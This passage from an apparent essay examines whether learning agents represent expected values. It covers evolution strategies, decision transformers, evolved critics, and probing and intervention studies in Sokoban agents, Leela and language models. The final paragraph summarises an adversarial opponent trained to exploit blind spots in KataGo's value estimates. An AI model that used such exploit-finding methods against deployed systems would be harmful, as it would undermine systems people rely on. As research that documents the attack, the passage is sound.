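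A single trial, however, returns only 1 or 0. If each copy gets one trial, the better copy scores higher 31 percent of the time, the worse copy scores higher 18 percent of the time, and otherwise they tie. ES therefore needs many episodes to estimate which way to change the parameters. Salimans and colleagues reduced the noise by testing changes in mirrored pairs like this one. They also replaced the returns with their ranks to keep one exceptional episode from dominating an update.

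Salimans and colleagues concluded that ES is attractive when episodes are long, actions have lasting effects and no good value estimates are available. A simple policy-gradient method adds randomness at every action, so the variance of its gradient estimate grows with the number of actions. ES avoids this growth because it adds randomness only once, to the weights. It also avoids the bias that critics and discounting can introduce.

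A large number of weights could cancel this advantage, because it gives ES more directions to search. In the worst case, the number of updates needed grows in proportion to the number of weights. Salimans and colleagues argued that the difficulty of the task matters more, and their larger networks did slightly better than their smaller ones on Atari games. The researchers had more trouble getting the copies to behave differently. On some games, randomly changed networks always took the same action whatever was on the screen, so there were no differences in behaviour for selection to act on. Normalising the signals inside the network largely solved this.

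### What it costs to do without a critic

Salimans and colleagues first used simulated control tasks to compare ES with TRPO, a policy-gradient method that researchers usually run with a critic. They measured how many time steps ES needed to match the progress TRPO made in five million steps, and how many it needed to make half that progress.

| Task | ES steps per TRPO step, half the progress | ES steps per TRPO step, full progress |
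|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 0.48 | 1.23 |
| Hopper | 3.64 | 6.94 |
| Walker2d | 5.69 | 7.88 |

ES needed seven to eight times as much experience as TRPO on the hopping and walking tasks, but often less on the others. The HalfCheetah result is surprising because the critic-free methods that de Oliveira and colleagues tested learned nothing on that task without discounting. Training without a critic therefore does not always require more experience, although TRPO's performance after five million steps may have been easy to match.

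Evolution strategies (ES) scored higher than the published results of A3C, an actor-critic method, on 23 of 51 Atari games and lower on 28. ES trained on a billion frames per game and A3C on 320 million, or about 193 and 62 days of play at the console's 60 frames a second. The two methods used similar amounts of computation because ES does not calculate gradients through the network or train a critic.

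Scores in individual games differed widely despite the near-even split. ES scored 9.5 in Breakout against A3C's 552, but 11,200 in Kangaroo against A3C's 106. Salimans and colleagues suspected that ES explores differently, because it trained a simulated humanoid to walk sideways and backwards, which they never saw with TRPO. ES still scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, as MuZero did. If no copy earns a point, there is no basis for selecting among them.

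ES can also divide its episodes among many computers, since each only has to send back one number per episode. With 1,440 cores, it learned humanoid walking in 10 minutes, compared with 11 hours on 18 cores. A species similarly spreads its trials over many animals living at once, so a method that uses a lot of experience need not take many generations, though each animal suffers the consequences of its own failures.

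Unlike natural selection, ES averages all the changes, good and bad, into one new policy. The genetic algorithm that Felipe Such and colleagues tested in *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017) is closer to natural selection because it copies successful networks and mutates the copies. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes the genetic algorithm's results as encouraging on networks with up to about four million weights. But *Genetic Drift Regularization* (2024) describes evolutionary methods as sample-inefficient and sometimes weaker than gradient-based reinforcement learning.

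### The effect of noise

In *Empirical Studies in Action Selection with Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Taylor and Stone (2007) changed the task to find out when evolution does better than learning values. In their simulated soccer game, three players try to keep the ball from two opponents. The player with the ball can hold it or pass to either the nearer or the farther teammate.

One method, Sarsa, learned the action values of these options. The other, NEAT, evolved a population of 100 networks that picked an option directly. NEAT starts with very simple networks, and its mutations can add units and connections as well as change weights.

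| Version of the game | Faster learner | Better final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy senses, noisy actions, random starts | Sarsa | NEAT |
| Accurate senses, noisy actions, random starts | Sarsa | Sarsa |
| No noise, fixed start | NEAT | NEAT |

Noise in the results of actions slowed evolution. A good policy could lose the ball quickly through bad luck, so NEAT had to test each network for about 60 episodes, or 6,000 episodes per generation. Without noise, one episode per network was enough. Sarsa could learn from every decision within an episode and average out the noise while learning.

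Noisy senses were a problem for Sarsa, which assumes that the agent's current observation is enough to predict what happens next. NEAT doesn't need this assumption and can evolve connections that store information about earlier observations. Animals face both kinds of noise. In the version of the task closest to their situation, Sarsa's values made learning faster, but NEAT eventually found a better policy.

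The methods used different kinds of network as well as different training, which weakens the comparison. Whiteson and colleagues used the best known set-up for Sarsa on this task, but a different one might have performed better in the noise-free game, which should suit a value learner.

### Evolution strategies for language models

Qiu and colleagues used ES to fine-tune every weight in models of up to 8 billion parameters, although most researchers had assumed that ES could not train models with billions of weights. They used only 30 changed copies per round, while earlier work had used 10,000 or more on far smaller networks. In their task, Countdown, the model must combine several given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

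| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO, groups of 30 | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 14.2% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2% | 35.3% | 38.8% | 51.6% |
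| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

ES did best on every model, even though Qiu and colleagues tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model and used the same ES settings throughout. They also report that ES needed fewer samples. This reverses the usual pattern, but the lack of a critic can't explain it, because GRPO has no critic either. ES varies the weights, while PPO and GRPO vary the tokens. Each changed copy always picks its most likely next token, so differences in score come entirely from the weights.

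The models had also learned a great deal from text before this training. Thirty copies may be enough because few changes to a pretrained model matter for such a narrow task, which would fit Salimans and colleagues' argument about difficulty. Natural selection had no pretrained animal to start from, so these results are weak evidence about how easily it could build good behaviour from nothing.

Researchers have since used ES for goals that are hard to express as credit for individual tokens. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes training that depends on how a model's direct answer to a question relates to its separate answer about its own knowledge. ES only needs a score for the two answers together.

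### Asking for a return

Decision transformers, introduced in 2021, avoid value estimates by copying recorded behaviour. As *ACT* (2023) explains, the designer labels every step of a recorded episode with the total reward that followed it. The network then learns to predict the action from that total, the state and the history. To use the trained network, the designer sets a target for the total reward. If the target is 10 and the first action earns 3, the next target is 7.

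The requested return is a number inside the agent that affects its actions, but it isn't an expected value. The designer chooses it, and it may be impossible to achieve.

The first problem is luck. Suppose a safe option always gives a reward of 6, while a gamble gives 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. The safe option is better, because the gamble averages only 5. But every recorded episode with a reward of 10 involved the gamble, so a network given a target of 10 will always gamble and will average 5. More data won't help, because the safe option never gives 10. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an experiment in which a decision transformer made this mistake. A value learner instead averages the gamble's results and picks the safe option.

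Asking for 6 would solve this example, but the designer would have to know in advance that 6 is the best achievable average. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) proposes grouping similar episodes and labelling each with its group's average return. This greatly improved performance on tasks with random outcomes. The new label is close to an expected value, so the change restores much of what the original method left out.

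The second problem is joining good parts of different episodes, which researchers call stitching. Suppose an agent first chooses between A, which earns 1, and B, which earns 0. Both lead to the same state, where it chooses between C, which earns 1, and D, which earns 0. The recorded episodes are A then D and B then C, each with a return of 1. The best plan, A then C, would earn 2, but it is not among the recorded episodes.

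A decision transformer asked for a return of 2 has no example of that return in its training data. A and B both led to 1 there, so the data give no basis for preferring A. A value learner works backwards from the second place, which is worth 1 because C is available there. A is therefore worth 1 + 1 = 2, and B is worth 0 + 1 = 1. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) uses a two-step task of this kind to prove that decision transformers can fail to stitch even when nothing is random. It proposes a learned model of the environment as a remedy, so learning values is not the only solution.

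Value-based learning from records can overrate actions that the records barely cover, and the agent cannot try those actions to correct the mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that decision transformers avoid some of these errors because they never estimate action values. But they need more favourable conditions to find the best policy than methods that work backwards through values. According to the economics survey, a 2022 proof requires nearly predictable outcomes, records that cover expert behaviour, and a unique best action for each return. A decision transformer is therefore a reasonable choice when the records contain good complete episodes and chance has little effect on outcomes.

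### Creatures that inherit their evaluations

A decision transformer or an ES policy normally stops learning once training ends, whereas animals keep learning. In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures that evolved and also learned during their lives. The creatures moved around a grid containing food, predators and hiding places. They reproduced when they had enough energy and died if they starved or a predator killed them, without being scored by a designer.

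Each creature had two neural networks. The action network chose its moves, and the evaluation network rated its current situation. A creature inherited the evaluation network's weights and kept them for life. It also inherited starting weights for the action network, which it changed by learning.

If moving north raised a creature's rating of its situation, for example from 0.4 to 0.6, the creature became more likely to move north in similar circumstances, and less likely if the rating fell. The change in rating has the same form as a temporal-difference error with no reward and no discounting. But a critic learns its values from rewards, while these creatures could only inherit better ratings from ancestors that had survived.

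Mitchell and Forrest report that populations with both evolution and learning lasted longest before dying out, closely followed by those with learning alone. Populations with evolution alone died out much sooner. The original study gave no error margins or code, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials of each design. They also tested short lists of adjustable rules in place of the neural networks.

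| Design | Average steps survived, neural networks | Average steps survived, rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning alone | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution alone | 837 | 1,013 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | Not tested |

The first three designs are in the same order as in the original. Adding learning to evolution gained about 239 steps with neural networks and 264 with rule lists, while adding evolution to learning gained only 61 and 128, respectively.

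However, the experiment was too short to judge evolution fairly. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo stopped every trial after 2,000 steps, whereas Ackley and Littman described effects that appeared over more than three million steps. With neural networks, evolution alone did worse than fixed random weights, so selection had not produced good behaviour by step 2,000.

The success of learning alone is also puzzling. Without inheritance, selection can't improve the evaluation network, so these creatures were presumably learning from arbitrary ratings, and accurate values probably don't explain their longer survival. Learning may have helped simply by changing the behavior of creatures that would otherwise have repeated the same bad move.

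### What became of the inherited evaluations

In the original experiment, Ackley and Littman also tracked the genes for approaching food. In early generations, the genes that rated food as good stayed nearly the same across the population, while the genes for the starting action network varied. Selection was apparently preserving the ratings because creatures needed them to learn to approach food. Later the pattern reversed, with creatures born approaching food and the genes that rated it beginning to vary.

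Mitchell and Forrest describe this as a version of the Baldwin effect, in which a behaviour that animals first have to learn gradually becomes innate, and illustrate it with a simpler model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan. Each network in that model has 20 connections, and only one of about a million possible settings works. Genes fix some connections and leave others open, and the network gets 1,000 random guesses at the open ones. A network with ten correct connections and ten open ones has a 62 percent chance of finding the answer, so selection can favour partly correct networks. Evolution found fully correct networks only when the networks could learn this way.

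Hinton and Nowlan's networks learned by guessing, with no estimate of value, so the Baldwin effect does not depend on an evaluator. In Ackley and Littman's world, the evaluator seems to have been useful until inherited behaviour could replace it. Food there was always good to eat, so a fixed response was enough. If the best food had kept changing, creatures would have had to keep learning, and selection should have preserved whatever guided their learning.

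Ackley and Littman also described an effect they called shielding, in which a good innate action network protects a badly adapted learning system from selection. An evaluator can therefore survive in a population after it stops being accurate. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed the Baldwin effect in these runs or measured its strength.

The strongest reason to expect an animal that learns to have an evaluator is that the outcomes that determine selection come too late to guide its learning. A creature cannot learn from its own death, and it produces offspring only after many actions. An internal rating can guide learning immediately. A simpler signal, such as a rise in energy after eating, might also guide learning, but neither version of the experiment tested creatures that learned from energy alone.

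Whiteson and colleagues tested learning values within a lifetime more directly. They evolved networks with NEAT as before, but treated each network's outputs as action values and trained the network by Q-learning while scoring it. This combination outperformed both ordinary NEAT and Q-learning with hand-designed networks on two tasks. In one, an underpowered car had to build up speed to climb a hill, and in the other, a server had to decide which job to process next. The combination evolved networks in the same way as ordinary NEAT, so the value learning must have contributed to its gain over NEAT.

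### Evolved critics that do not predict returns

In all these experiments, the designers decided whether an agent would have an evaluator. Ackley and Littman's creatures could inherit a useless evaluation network, but they couldn't lose it or save the resources needed to run it. A fuller test of Spurrett's hypothesis would start with agents that only act, let mutations add or remove an evaluator, and make running one use up some of the agent's resources. *Learning and evolution* (Pagliuca, 2023) reports that, after more than three decades, researchers still disagree about even the simpler question of when learning helps evolution. It finds that the answer depends on conditions such as noise during learning and selection.

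In *Reinforcement learning beyond the Bellman equation*, Leite, Candadai and Izquierdo studied what kind of evaluator evolves when agents must have one. They evolved critics for the pendulum task in populations of 160. Each critic trained a new actor for 50 episodes, and the critic's fitness was the actor's score after training. Nothing required the critics to predict rewards. They compared the evolved critics with those from DDPG, an actor-critic method that trains its critic by bootstrapping.

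The evolved critics trained actors about as well as the DDPG critics did, but their values were very different. Across 72,000 state-action pairs, the average correlation was 0.76 between the values of two DDPG critics, −0.03 between those of an evolved critic and a DDPG critic, and 0.07 between those of two evolved critics.

The actors could still learn because, like TD3's actor, they used only the slope of the critic's output. Adding 50 to the value of every action in one state and subtracting 20 in another doesn't change the slopes. The slopes from evolved and DDPG critics correlated at 0.45 on average, not far below the 0.53 between two DDPG critics. But the evolved critics were more specialised and did worse at first when training smaller actors.

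Leite and colleagues studied only one simple task, but their result raises a problem for the hypothesis, because selection can favour an internal evaluator that helps an agent learn even if its output is not an expected value. TD-Gammon also worked with inaccurate values, because it only compared moves from the same position. Search needs more accurate values because it compares the ends of different lines of play, and an error of 50 in one could change the agent's choice. Selection should therefore favour accurate expected values most strongly in agents that compare different future situations.

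## What networks contain when inspected

Leite and colleagues evolved critics that trained actors well, although the critics' outputs did not track expected returns. An output labelled a value may therefore not represent an expected value. An agent represents an expected value only if it has a distinct state for that value, the state tracks the return, and the agent uses the state to produce its behaviour. Value outputs are the obvious candidates, but a policy's probabilities might also qualify, and so might activity patterns that form inside a network without anyone designing them.

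### Value outputs

AlphaZero's value output passes all three tests, but it passes the second only partly because its estimates are worst in positions it rarely visited in training. Q-learning agents also pass, since they choose between actions by comparing the actions' estimated values.

A PPO critic passes the third test only during training, however much information it contains, because the finished agent acts without it. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) examines a PPO critic in Crafter, a simple survival game in which the player gathers materials and has to eat, drink and sleep. The paper changes one feature of a situation, keeps the rest fixed, and records how the critic's estimate changes. After long training, the estimates reflected the conditions for collecting a diamond and the effects of food and water on health.

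The study concludes that the critic contains a model of the game's world. That seems too strong, because a critic can learn that situations with more water tend to end better without being able to predict what happens next. The experiment shows that the critic's estimates depend on the right features, which is better evidence than a correlation. But it doesn't establish that the finished policy evaluates water, because the policy may only have learned to drink when water runs low.

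Spurrett accepts the philosopher Nicholas Shea's 2014 argument that reward prediction errors represent other representations. The temporal-difference error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), tends to be positive when V(s) is too low. Shea takes the error to be about the estimate V(s), which must itself represent something if it can be too low. Spurrett adds that these reward predictions are one version of what he calls preferences.

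Actor-critic learning uses the error signal twice, and each use fits a different reading of it. When the signal trains the actor, it matters only that the action turned out well, so a sceptic could say that a positive error only registers that events went better than usual, which is a fact about the world. When the signal corrects the critic, it indicates an error in the estimate, so Shea's reading is better there. The argument does not extend to every agent that learns from rewards. Basic REINFORCE has no prediction to correct, and GRPO subtracts an average of results it has already obtained.

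Spurrett also adopts Shea's wider theory of representation, which allows several kinds of process to determine what a state represents. If training is one of them, a value output represents expected return because training kept the settings that predicted returns. On this theory, the evolved critics represent which way to adjust an action, not how much reward to expect, because selection preserved them for their slopes.

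### What a policy's probabilities reveal

Soft actor-critic and similar methods reward an agent for varying its actions as well as for its results. In each state, the best policy under such a scheme maximises

Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) − α Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

The first sum is the expected return. The rest is the entropy bonus, which rewards variety, and α sets its size. Q here includes any bonuses the agent will collect later.

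At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another cannot raise the total. This requires Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s) to be the same for every action. If V(s) stands for this shared quantity, then

log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / α

V(s) is the average of the shared quantity over the policy's actions, so it is the value of the state with the bonus included. The log probability of an action is therefore its advantage divided by α.

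| Action values | α | V | Probabilities | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.613 | 88% and 12% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.913 | 88% and 12% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 6 and 4 | 1 | 6.127 | 88% and 12% | 7.4 to 1 |

Adding 0.3 to both action values doesn't change the policy. If α is known, the difference between the two values can therefore be calculated from the action probabilities, but the values themselves cannot.

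Many real policies contain less information than this. Without the bonus, the best policy puts all its probability on the best action, so its probabilities don't show how much worse the other actions are. In Asadulaev and colleagues' description, GRPO penalises a language model for moving away from a fixed reference model. The same derivation then gives the advantage as α times the change in log probability from the reference model. A word's high probability doesn't by itself indicate a high advantage, because the word may just have been common in the training text.

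To compare lines of play, a search needs the overall level of value, which the policy's probabilities leave out. For example, if the actions available at the end of one line are worth 0.6 and 0.4, and those at the end of another are worth −0.6 and −0.8, then with α at 0.1 the policy's probabilities are 88 and 12 percent in both places. The search can't use them to tell that the first line is better. A value output would give 0.61 for the first and −0.59 for the second. An animal choosing between two waterholes would have the same problem if it had only a ranking of what to do at each.

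In principle, a policy can supply the level. In a one-player task with no chance events and no discounting, Q(s,a) is the reward plus the value of the next state, so

V(s) = r + V(s′) − α log π(a|s)

Adding up the rewards and the log-probability terms along a line to the end of the episode, where V is zero, recovers V(s). But this requires following the line to the end, which a leaf value makes unnecessary, and the result is exact only if the policy is exactly optimal.

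### Rankings and preferences

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that choice does not need stored values, and that brain signals that correlate with value also fit other explanations, such as the animal learning directly what to do in each situation. The identity above supports part of their case because many different sets of values produce the same policy, so choices alone cannot show that an animal has a particular set, or any set at all.

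Artificial agents confirm that a system can choose actions successfully without computing values. PPO agents and Leela's policy network do this, but they were trained with the help of value estimates, so they support Hayden and Niv's claim about choosing but not their claim about learning. Agents trained by evolution strategies or GRPO are better evidence about learning, because those methods don't use a learned value function.

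Spurrett would not count any of these agents against his hypothesis, because he regards a policy that ranks actions as "close enough to having preferences". He later made the stronger claim that a policy ranks the actions in each state as better or equally good, which is what his argument requires preferences to do.

This reading could make the hypothesis trivial. A chess network that only copies moves, a policy trained with evolution strategies and a language model trained with GRPO would all have preferences. Removing an agent's critic would never remove its preferences, so the success of a critic-free agent could not count against the claim that preferences are useful. The clearest remaining example of something without preferences would be a device like the airbag.

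Spurrett has some grounds for the generous reading, because his argument concerns the choice among actions available now, and a ranking is enough to pick the best one. But he also defines preferences as states that represent expected values, and a ranking does not represent those. The stricter definition is better for testing the hypothesis because an agent can fail to meet it. By that definition, a policy contains only comparisons between actions, or at best their advantages on an unknown scale.

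The difference matters when circumstances change, such as when a waterhole dries up. An animal that predicts where each path leads can lower the waterhole's value once, and every path to it becomes less attractive. An animal with only a policy has to relearn what to do at the start of each path.

### Plans inside Sokoban agents

Values might also form inside a network without appearing in its outputs. Researchers look for such information with probes, which are small models trained to predict a fact from the network's internal activity. McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero for human chess concepts at every depth of the network and at many points in training. They could predict many concepts more accurately from the internal activity than from the board input, which suggests that the network had computed them. The concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run.

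McGrath and colleagues caution that probing measures only correlation, so the third test still requires researchers to change the internal activity.

Some of the clearest interventions have been on Sokoban agents. Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced one of these agents, DRC, in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). DRC is not given the rules or a search procedure. Its network runs several rounds of computation before each move and carries its internal activity over to the next. Like a planner, it solves more levels when researchers make it wait before its first move.

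Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC agent. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Each probe had only 160 parameters and read the activity at a single square's position. These probes did far better than probes that read the board directly, and their combined predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps, the routes matched its later moves more closely.

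They then built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short route. They added the activity pattern that the probe associated with "never" at the squares on the short route, and the pattern for moving in the long route's direction where that route began. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated it with patterns from untrained probes.

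| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, untrained probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did better than the untrained probes at every layer, although results with the untrained probes varied widely and some of their patterns worked by luck. The agent therefore uses its plans. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that such plans predict a DRC agent's actions about 50 steps ahead. The agent also sometimes paces at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute.

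An agent that revises its plans must evaluate them somehow, even though a plan is not itself an expected value. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) identifies part of the mechanism for doing this. Certain sets of units, called path channels, store the direction in which the agent will push a box from each square. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Activity is negative at obstacles, and the negative values spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it.

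AlphaZero's search similarly passes a bad evaluation back up its tree. But the negative activity in the Sokoban network affects behaviour by marking a route as blocked, not by estimating how much reward the route would bring. The network can apparently reject a bad plan this way without giving the whole plan a value. Sokoban may make this easier than chess does, because a blocked route is unusable, while most legal chess moves differ only in how good they are.

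### Moves that Leela finds and then drops

Leela's policy network also looks ahead in some positions. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* tested it on roughly 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not, selected from 900,000 puzzles that each had a single winning move. A probe could use the network's activity in each puzzle's starting position to predict the player's second move, after the opponent's reply, with 92 percent accuracy.

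To test whether the network used this information, the researchers slightly altered each position, ran the network on it, and copied the activity at one square into a run on the original position. In the tenth layer, replacing the activity at the destination of the player's second move cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The largest effect at any unrelated square averaged 0.55. The network therefore computes something about the future and uses it, though the researchers again decoded a sequence of moves, not an expected value.

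Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the same network often computes the right move and then outputs a different one. They fed the activity from each layer into the policy output to see which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, some earlier layer ranked the winning move first but the final layer did not. The look-ahead mechanism still worked in these puzzles. In 87.3 percent of them the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3 percent the network chose a quiet move instead.

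In 97.0 percent of these puzzles, the value output rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the policy's choice. The comparison favors the value output, because it evaluates positions one move later than the position the policy is given. Sandmann and colleagues also selected puzzles in which the policy would play the rest of the winning line correctly, which probably raised the figure. Still, the network contains a value estimate that would usually have corrected the policy's move, and the policy does not use that estimate when choosing a move.

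When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the puzzles, an average of 93.1 percent of its visits went to the winning move. Training would therefore have corrected the policy if such positions had come up often enough. The researchers suggest that the policy learned to play safely, which works in most positions but fails in these.

To test this, they measured how much each layer's preferred moves improved king safety, threats and similar features, as scored by an older version of Stockfish. Later layers tended to favour safer moves. Adjusting the thirteenth layer's activity to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the policy recovered 71.7 percent of the dropped solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the best setting solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before.

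The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a similar case in the 1970s. A programmer complained that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The description was accurate and useful, but Dennett pointed out that no part of the program contained an explicit rule to do this. The tendency came from many parts working together. Leela's caution may be similar. The researchers inferred it from the moves each layer favors, and they do not know exactly how the network implements it. Their adjustment shows that activity in the thirteenth layer affects how cautiously the policy plays, but the network may have no distinct state that represents safety as valuable. An observer can therefore truthfully say that a program values something even if the program fails the first test.

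### Values inside language models

Language models used as agents have no value output, but Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found information about action values inside three of them. These were the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS.

In the first task, the model crosses a five-by-five grid with obstacles and sees only the squares next to it, though it can remember earlier ones. The researchers trained a probe to predict, for each possible move, how far the model would still be from the goal by the shortest route it knew of. In the second task, WebShop, the model shops on a simulated website and gets a reward based on how well its purchase matches the instructions. The researchers estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue from that click 40 times and averaging the rewards.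 A probe then predicted which of two products had the higher value.

| Task and model | Probe right, model's choice wrong | Model's choice right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 58.3% | 1.8% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS 20B | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 34.2% | 0.2% |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS 20B | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| WebShop, Qwen 32B | 39.8% | 9.5% |

The models often chose wrong when the probe was right, and the reverse was rare. In WebShop, the models preferred the better product only 49 to 55 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Some of these mistakes may have been minor, since the comparison records only which product was better, not by how much.

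The grid result does not quite meet the second test. Distance along the best known route is not the return the model can expect, because the smaller Qwen model went back and forth between the same squares in 81 percent of its attempts and reached the goal in only 13 percent. The WebShop values do estimate the model's own expected reward, but matching the words in a product's description to the instructions was already a strong predictor, so the probe may have relied partly on such information.

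For the third test, Luo and colleagues changed the models' internal activity. Moving it in the direction that the probe associated with higher value had limited and inconsistent effects on choices. They then measured how the activity differs when the options' values differ, and added those differences instead, which shifted choices more reliably, especially in later layers. The direction that best predicts value is therefore not always the one that affects the model's choices.

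In a further test, a controller used the probe to identify the better action and then pushed the model towards it. Success on 100 test grids rose from 14 to 30 percent for the smaller Qwen model and from 58 to 64 percent for GPT-OSS. The controller also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the grid, which may explain part of this improvement. In WebShop, the larger Qwen model's average reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452. The gains show that the information was good enough to act on, but not that the models were using it, since the controller read the values and compared them.

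Miller and colleagues also found value signals in rats that had little effect on the choice being made. Those signals were used in learning. Nobody has found a similar use for the values in these language models, though a training program could use them that way. Luo and colleagues cite work by Choi and colleagues that estimates expected reward from a language model's hidden states for use in reinforcement learning.

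Other probes look for the value of a whole prompt. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model will succeed before it writes any of its answer. When GPT-OSS used long reasoning, a linear probe ranked a success above a failure 64 percent of the time (chance is 50 percent). A small neural network raised this to 76 percent. However, it did worse than the linear probe at predicting exact success rates under long reasoning, so the signal may still become harder to find there.

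GRPO uses a group of attempts to estimate a prompt's state value, which is the expected success on that prompt. A probe could learn to predict this value largely by recognising hard problems. The same models' activity also predicts how difficult people find a problem, and Li and colleagues found that a trained critic's early predictions mainly reflected difficulty. A probe that predicts expected success partly meets the second test but gives no evidence on the third.

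### Whether values form unaided

Most of these networks were trained to output values, so anything like an evaluation that researchers find inside them may be a result of that training and cannot show that values arise without it. AlphaZero and Leela each have a value output attached to the layers that also produce the policy, so training pushed those layers to hold information about expected results. The DRC agents learned by an actor-critic method and also had a value output.

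Language models are better candidates, because any critic used with them is usually a separate network. But they learned from text in which people often wrote about which option was better and why. A model could pick up evaluations from that text without any pressure to act efficiently.

A cleaner test would use a policy trained from the start by evolution strategies, or from sampled returns alone. Researchers could train a probe on the network's activity to predict the agent's returns, then compare it with probes trained on the raw input and on a network with random weights. If the probe on the trained network did much better, they could alter the activity that carried the information and check whether the agent's choices changed as they should if its expected return had changed. A positive result would show that expected values can form in a network that no one trained to predict them.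 A negative result would be less informative, because the network might represent the values in a form the probe cannot read.

### The reward scale that designers supply

Even that experiment would leave out part of what an animal has to do. In Sokoban, the agent in *An investigation of model-free planning* gets 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. The designers fixed every trade-off in advance by choosing these rewards, so the value output only has to predict the total. For example, putting one more box on a target is worth up to 100 extra steps.

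Crafter comes closer to an animal's situation, because the player needs food, water and rest. But its standard reward gives 1 point for a new achievement and 0.1 for each point of health regained, so a critic learns how water affects a total that the designers defined. Of the agents described so far, only Ackley and Littman's creatures were not scored by a designer. They inherited their evaluations from ancestors that had survived.

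An animal has no outside source that tells it how much thirst is worth how much danger, so it has to build a common scale as well as predict where its actions fall on it. Spurrett cites evidence that animals build such a scale. Klein, Deaner and Platt found that neurons involved in directing monkeys' eyes reflected the value of both social rewards and drinks. A survey of experiments on people found that activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, varied with money, food, pain and reputation. The success of value networks shows that predicting a total can help an agent once the total exists, but it doesn't show how hard the scale is to build.

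The value scale that animals build may also lack a fixed baseline. Spurrett notes that neurons tend to encode quantities relative to a shifting baseline, and that adding poor options to a choice can shrink the represented difference between the better ones. AlphaZero's value output uses the same scale in every position, so its search can compare positions at the ends of very different lines of play. If an animal's value signals shift with the available options, they may work well for choosing among those options but much less well for comparing situations.

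## Which deployed systems kept a value function

Developers of programs that have to win matches or prove theorems choose whether to train a value function and whether to run it during play. Their choices are weaker evidence than an experiment, because developers almost never build the same program both with and without a value function. But the programs cover tasks that the controlled studies did not, such as poker and real-time strategy games, where players have to act on incomplete information, as animals do.

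### Chess and Go

Stockfish has a value network but no policy network. Ruoss and colleagues describe the Stockfish 16 network as highly specialised for speed. Its developers trained it on the evaluations of an earlier Stockfish version that used human chess heuristics. Leela Chess Zero uses a much larger network, which also has a policy output, and examines far fewer positions. Despite these differences, both programs search and use a learned value to evaluate the position at the end of each line.

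The search also allocates time among moves. Stockfish 16 had a rating of 2711 when it searched each legal move for 50 milliseconds, and 2935 when it used about the same total time for a single search that could concentrate on the promising moves.

KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, follows AlphaZero's design and uses values in its search during both training and play. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat it. The opponent was a poor Go player, but it steered games into unusual positions where KataGo was about to lose a large group of stones. KataGo's value output continued to indicate an almost certain win until it was too late to save the stones. Search did not reliably correct the error, probably because the network's values for the positions that followed were also wrong.

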